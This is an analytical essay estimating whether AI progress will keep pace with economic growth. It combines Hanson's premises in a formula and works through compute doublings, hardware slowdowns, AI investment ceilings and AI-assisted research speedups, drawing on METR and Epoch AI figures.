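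METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, though the change was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers posted online each month roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. By August, AI had also helped solve three problems that year from well-known lists of open problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture, for which Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. METR considered three solutions only weak evidence of a faster pace.

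METR found no clear acceleration in the third area, algorithmic improvement. It examined seven records, including those for the NanoGPT speedrun, another contest in training neural networks quickly, compression, chess and several kinds of mathematical calculation. The two training contests are the closest to AI research, and their records improved no faster than past trends would suggest.

AI companies have good reason to keep their best training methods secret, so their research may be speeding up in ways the public record doesn't show. Anthropic has also limited how much one of its public models will help with developing leading AI systems, which would slow outside researchers but not its own. Still, the comparison suggests that AI research is not uniquely easy to automate. AI seems to help most where a computer can check an answer cheaply, which is truer of mathematics and security than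 of training a large model, where a single test can cost millions of dollars.

Academic papers are a poor guide to whether automated research favours AI over other fields. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of papers on a leading preprint site had grown fastest in AI. But papers across the site didn't seem to contain more results, and many of the additional AI papers were about language models.

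Mathematics and software security also make up very little of the economy, so even enormous progress in them barely changes the ratio. The ratio depends on the average field, where AI has had little effect so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

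Nearly all of AI's present contribution to AI research is therefore a gain relative to other fields. The gain may be 1.5- to 2-fold at Anthropic, though Google DeepMind's finding suggests that other companies have gained less. Anthropic's figure is close to the limit Hanson set, even though people still direct the research. The advantage would shrink if AI became equally useful in factories, hospitals and farms, because innovation there would speed up too. Until then, AI progress can pull further ahead of economic growth as AI gets better at improving AI.

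## What the factors imply together

Hanson judged that slower hardware gains and a smaller role for innovation would halve the pace of AI progress relative to economic growth, and that the boosts to AI research would less than double it. He gave no formula for combining these factors, but a simple one shows how large a boost AI research would need for AI to keep up with the economy.

### One formula for the four premises

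*new relative pace ÷ old relative pace = s × (1 − h + h·k) × b*

- *s* is the amount of innovation in each economic doubling, compared with today. If all growth now comes from innovation, as Hanson's arithmetic assumes, *s* is innovation's future share of growth.
- *h* is hardware's share of past AI progress, including any algorithmic gains that better hardware made possible.
- *k* is hardware's future pace divided by its past pace, with both measured against innovation in other fields.
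- *b* is the boost to AI research beyond whatever boost other fields receive.

The part in brackets splits AI progress into a share *h* that slows with hardware and a remainder that continues as before. If *s*, *h* and *k* are all one half, the bracket equals 0.75 and the whole formula equals 0.375 × *b*. AI then keeps pace with the economy only if *b* is about 2.7.

| Case | *s* | *h* | *k* | Relative pace without a boost | Boost needed to keep pace |
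|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 2.7 |
| Algorithms wholly follow hardware | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Hardware doesn't slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Innovation's share of growth falls from two thirds to one half | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Growth depends on innovation as much as now | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

Even with a boost of two, the most Hanson considered possible, AI progress would lag behind economic growth in the first two cases and, just barely, in the third. In the last two, a boost within that limit would be enough for AI to keep up.

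The second case is worse for AI than the table shows, because it needs the largest boost but rules out the most likely source of one, more researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experimental computing as the only input to algorithmic progress, so algorithms follow hardware and extra researchers, human or AI, achieve nothing.

The result is most sensitive to *s* and *b*, since halving either one halves it. Hardware matters less. When *h* is one half, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the result by a quarter, and even if chips never improved again, it would fall by at most half.

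The two important inputs, *s* and *b*, are both uncertain. If human-level AI is ten of the old doublings away, the earlier estimates of how accumulation outpaces research put *s* between 0.4, for an economy that doubles monthly, and 0.86, for one that doubles every five years. If *b* is 1.75, the middle of the range for Anthropic today, and *h* and *k* are one half, relative pace falls to 0.53 of its old level in the economy that doubles monthly but rises to 1.13 in the slower one. The range for *b* is even wider, because *b* has no fixed upper limit if AI's improvement of AI research sustains itself.

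### When slower chips also slow the economy

The formula treats its inputs as independent, so *k* can fall while everything else stays the same. This assumption is reasonable today, when computers are a small part of the economy. It fails if computers do most of the economy's work, because slower hardware progress would then slow economic growth too.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes an economy in which machines do every job. Growth comes from accumulating computers and robots, and could rise towards 20 to 30 percent a year, which the paper gives as the historical pace of Moore's law. If output grew exactly as fast as computing, computing would double each time the economy did. A hardware slowdown would make both doublings take longer, but they would still happen together.

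The growth model Hanson built before his book gives a similar result. The table below applies his formula with computer prices halving every two years, as he assumed, and then every four years.

| Who does the work | Computer prices halve every | Growth per year | Price halvings per economic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | 2 years | 4.3% | 8.0 |
| Mostly people | 4 years | 3.6% | 4.8 |
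| Machines | 2 years | 45% | 0.77 |
| Machines | 4 years | 25% | 0.70 |

A hardware slowdown of this size reduces AI's hardware gains per economic doubling by 40 percent while people do most work, but by only 9 percent once machines have taken over that work.

AI progress could even speed up relative to economic growth. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from hardware and the other half, from algorithms, continues at its old yearly speed. When hardware progress slows by half, AI progress slows to 75 percent of its former speed, but the machine economy's growth slows to 55 percent, so AI makes over a third more progress per doubling of the economy. If algorithmic progress instead slows as much as hardware progress, AI's relative pace falls by the same 9 percent.

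This objection removes most of the effect of slower chips in a machine economy, but not the effect of faster growth. The drop from 8 price halvings to 0.77 happens when the economy speeds up, and it is far larger than the effect of any later hardware slowdown.

Hardware progress may also respond to growth. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the efficiency of both chips and algorithms depend on how much firms spend on research. Better chips would then arrive sooner in a richer economy, and *k* would be higher than the trend in calendar time suggests. In the model, better software also improves every existing computer, while better hardware improves only new ones. This difference would matter less in a fast-growing economy, because if the stock of computers doubled every month, at least half of them would always be less than a month old.

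### When copied workers bring computers with them

The other objection concerns *s*. The formula assumes that growth from accumulation contributes nothing to AI, which would be true if the economy grew by adding ditch-diggers and bulldozers. But ems run on computers, and Hanson wrote in *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that their population could grow as fast as factories can make the hardware. Doubling the number of em workers therefore means doubling the computers, and AI researchers could use some of them.

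The size of this effect depends on how much computing used to grow each time the economy doubled. In the two decades before Hanson's survey, each doubling of the economy came with about a 180-fold increase in computing, or 7.5 doublings. Cheaper computing accounted for 6.5 of those doublings, and higher spending accounted for the other one.

With *s* and *k* both at one half, the formula cuts all 7.5 doublings to a quarter, leaving 1.9. It should cut only the 6.5 that depend on innovation, leaving 1.6, and then add the one doubling that comes from having twice as many computers. The total is then 2.6, which is 35 percent of the original 7.5 instead of 25 percent. If hardware accounts for half of AI progress, this correction raises the relative pace without a boost from 0.375 to 0.425 and lowers the boost needed to keep pace from 2.7 to 2.4. If algorithms wholly follow hardware, the boost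 needed falls from 4 to 2.9.

So the correction is modest, and it assumes that AI research keeps its share of computers. Ems would compete for those computers, and their work would pay for most of them.

A larger gain could come when machines take over from people. In Hanson's growth model, computers' share of output then jumps from 2 to 27 percent. If AI research kept a constant share of all computing, it would get about 13 times as much computing relative to the size of the economy. That is almost four doublings, half of what an economic doubling used to bring, but it can happen only once.

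### Counting compute doublings

The number of times AI's computing doubles while the economy doubles once is a useful measure in its own right, because it doesn't require a guess at *h* or *b*:

*compute doublings per economic doubling = ln(yearly growth factor of computing) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of output)*

According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year and the price-performance of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year. The table combines these rates with economic growth of either 3 percent, which is close to the recent world average, or a hypothetical 30 percent.

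| Case | Growth in computing per year | Economic growth per year | Compute doublings per economic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decades before Hanson's survey | 1.41-fold | 4.7% | 7.5 |
| Largest training runs since 2020 | 5-fold | 3% | 54 |
| AI chips sold per quarter since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 3% | 31 |
| AI's share of spending stops rising | 1.53-fold | 3% | 14.5 |
| Same, in a fast-growing economy | 1.94-fold | 30% | 2.5 |
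| Copying alone, with no better chips | Same as the economy | Any rate | 1 |

The first two rows measure slightly different things, since one counts the computing available to researchers and the other counts the computing used in single training runs. The first row also uses Hanson's estimate that the economy doubles every fifteen years. If the economy was growing at 3.5 percent a year, the figure would be 10 instead of 7.5. Neither issue is nearly large enough to explain the jump to 54.

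Of those 54 doublings, better chips supply 13.5 and economic growth supplies one. The remaining 40 or so come from increases in AI's share of the world's spending, the largest runs' share of AI computing, and the share of the year that a run lasts. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which accounts for 11 of the 40. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that leading developers should reach around 2027.

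In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) conclude that a rising fraction of all computing going to AI research can't make up for a slowdown in Moore's law forever, because that fraction can't exceed one. As a rough sign of how fast it has risen, they compare Nvidia's revenue with total US investment in computer equipment. The ratio was 1 percent in 2001, 3 percent in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022.

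If the shares stopped rising, compute doublings per economic doubling would fall by almost three quarters, from 54 to 14.5. AI's relative pace would fall by the same proportion if algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing, and by over a third if computing accounts for half of AI progress. This slowdown would happen even with chips improving as fast as before and researchers just as inventive.

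But 14.5 doublings of computing per economic doubling is still about twice the figure for the decades that Hanson's respondents looked back on. AI progress would therefore slow relative to the economy compared with the 2020s, but not compared with the 1990s. Chip progress would also have to slow for the ratio to return to the old figure. If price-performance grew at only 21 percent a year, the rate for graphics processors when the number format stays fixed, each economic doubling would bring 7.4 doublings of computing.

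Faster economic growth has a larger effect than either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* shows that a model economy can grow by more than 30 percent a year even without technological progress, if AI workers are cheap enough to run. Computers never improve in that model, so computing doubles once each time the economy doubles. If chips keep improving at 49 percent a year, computing doubles 2.5 times per economic doubling. The number is this low because an economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in 2.6 years, which leaves chips little time to improve.

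That figure is probably too low, since an economy growing at 30 percent a year would spend more on chip research. But that research would have to speed up hardware progress enormously to make up the difference. Price-performance would have to rise about 35-fold a year to bring 14.5 compute doublings in 2.6 years, and more than fivefold a year to get back to even 7.5.

### How near spending is to its ceiling

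AI's share of spending is still low enough to rise for a while. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that global capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1 percent of world output and equals about 3 percent of US output, although not all of the money goes to US data centres.

Spending within the United States is somewhat lower. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds up what American businesses spend on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings. The total reached 2.5 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a stable average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. Some of this equipment is unrelated to AI, so the increase of 1.2 percentage points is a better measure of the boom than the total.

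These shares are growing fast. The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Their combined spending forecast for the year fell slightly in October, to between $720 billion and $740 billion, but only because suppliers were late delivering capacity to Microsoft.

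Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that US investment in AI infrastructure will average 3.6 percent of output a year from 2025 to 2032. Relative to the economy, that would be a bigger investment boom than those in canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications. He expects capital spending by five of the largest companies to pass $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in.

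Even extreme assumptions leave little room for growth at the present speed. Suppose the world put a fifth of its output into AI, which is about three quarters of everything it now invests. AI's share of output would rise 20-fold, adding 4.3 doublings of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If OpenAI took over all the rest, its training runs could double three more times. The rising shares now supply about 1.7 doublings a year, so growth at that speed would use up all 7.3 in a little over four years. OpenAI could gain a few more doublings by moving computing from experiments to training, but its research would suffer.

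Nobody expects spending to go that far, and most forecasts have its growth slowing around the end of the decade. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and finds that investment, chips and energy could all support present trends until 2030.

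Growth could also slow gradually, well before money runs out, because investors prefer to see what one generation of data centres earns before they pay for the next, and larger projects take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. On past trends, a single company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Epoch is more confident that there will be a delay than about its length, and notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical.

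The disagreement over dates hardly matters when progress is measured per economic doubling. At 3 percent growth the economy takes 23 years to double, so both 2030 and 2035 fall in the first half of the next doubling. Even if OpenAI used all 7.3 doublings of headroom in the extreme case, the next economic doubling would include about 22 doublings of computing in total, less than half of the 54 expected at the present rate.

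Once the leading AI companies can no longer take computing from others, quadrupling their computing each year would require the world's AI spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

Such growth would speed up AI progress per year but slow it relative to the economy. If AI's share of spending stayed constant, its computing would grow 1.9-fold a year in an economy growing at 30 percent, compared with 1.5-fold at 3 percent. But the faster economy would double sooner, leaving algorithms less time to improve in each doubling. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, as it has recently, it doubles 37 times while the slow economy doubles once, but only about 4 times while the fast one does. Adding the gains from computing brings the totals to 52 doublings in the slow economy and fewer than 7 in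 the fast one. For AI to make as much progress per economic doubling in both, algorithms in the fast economy would have to improve about twelve times as fast as they do now. AI's help with research has so far made progress at Anthropic perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as fast.
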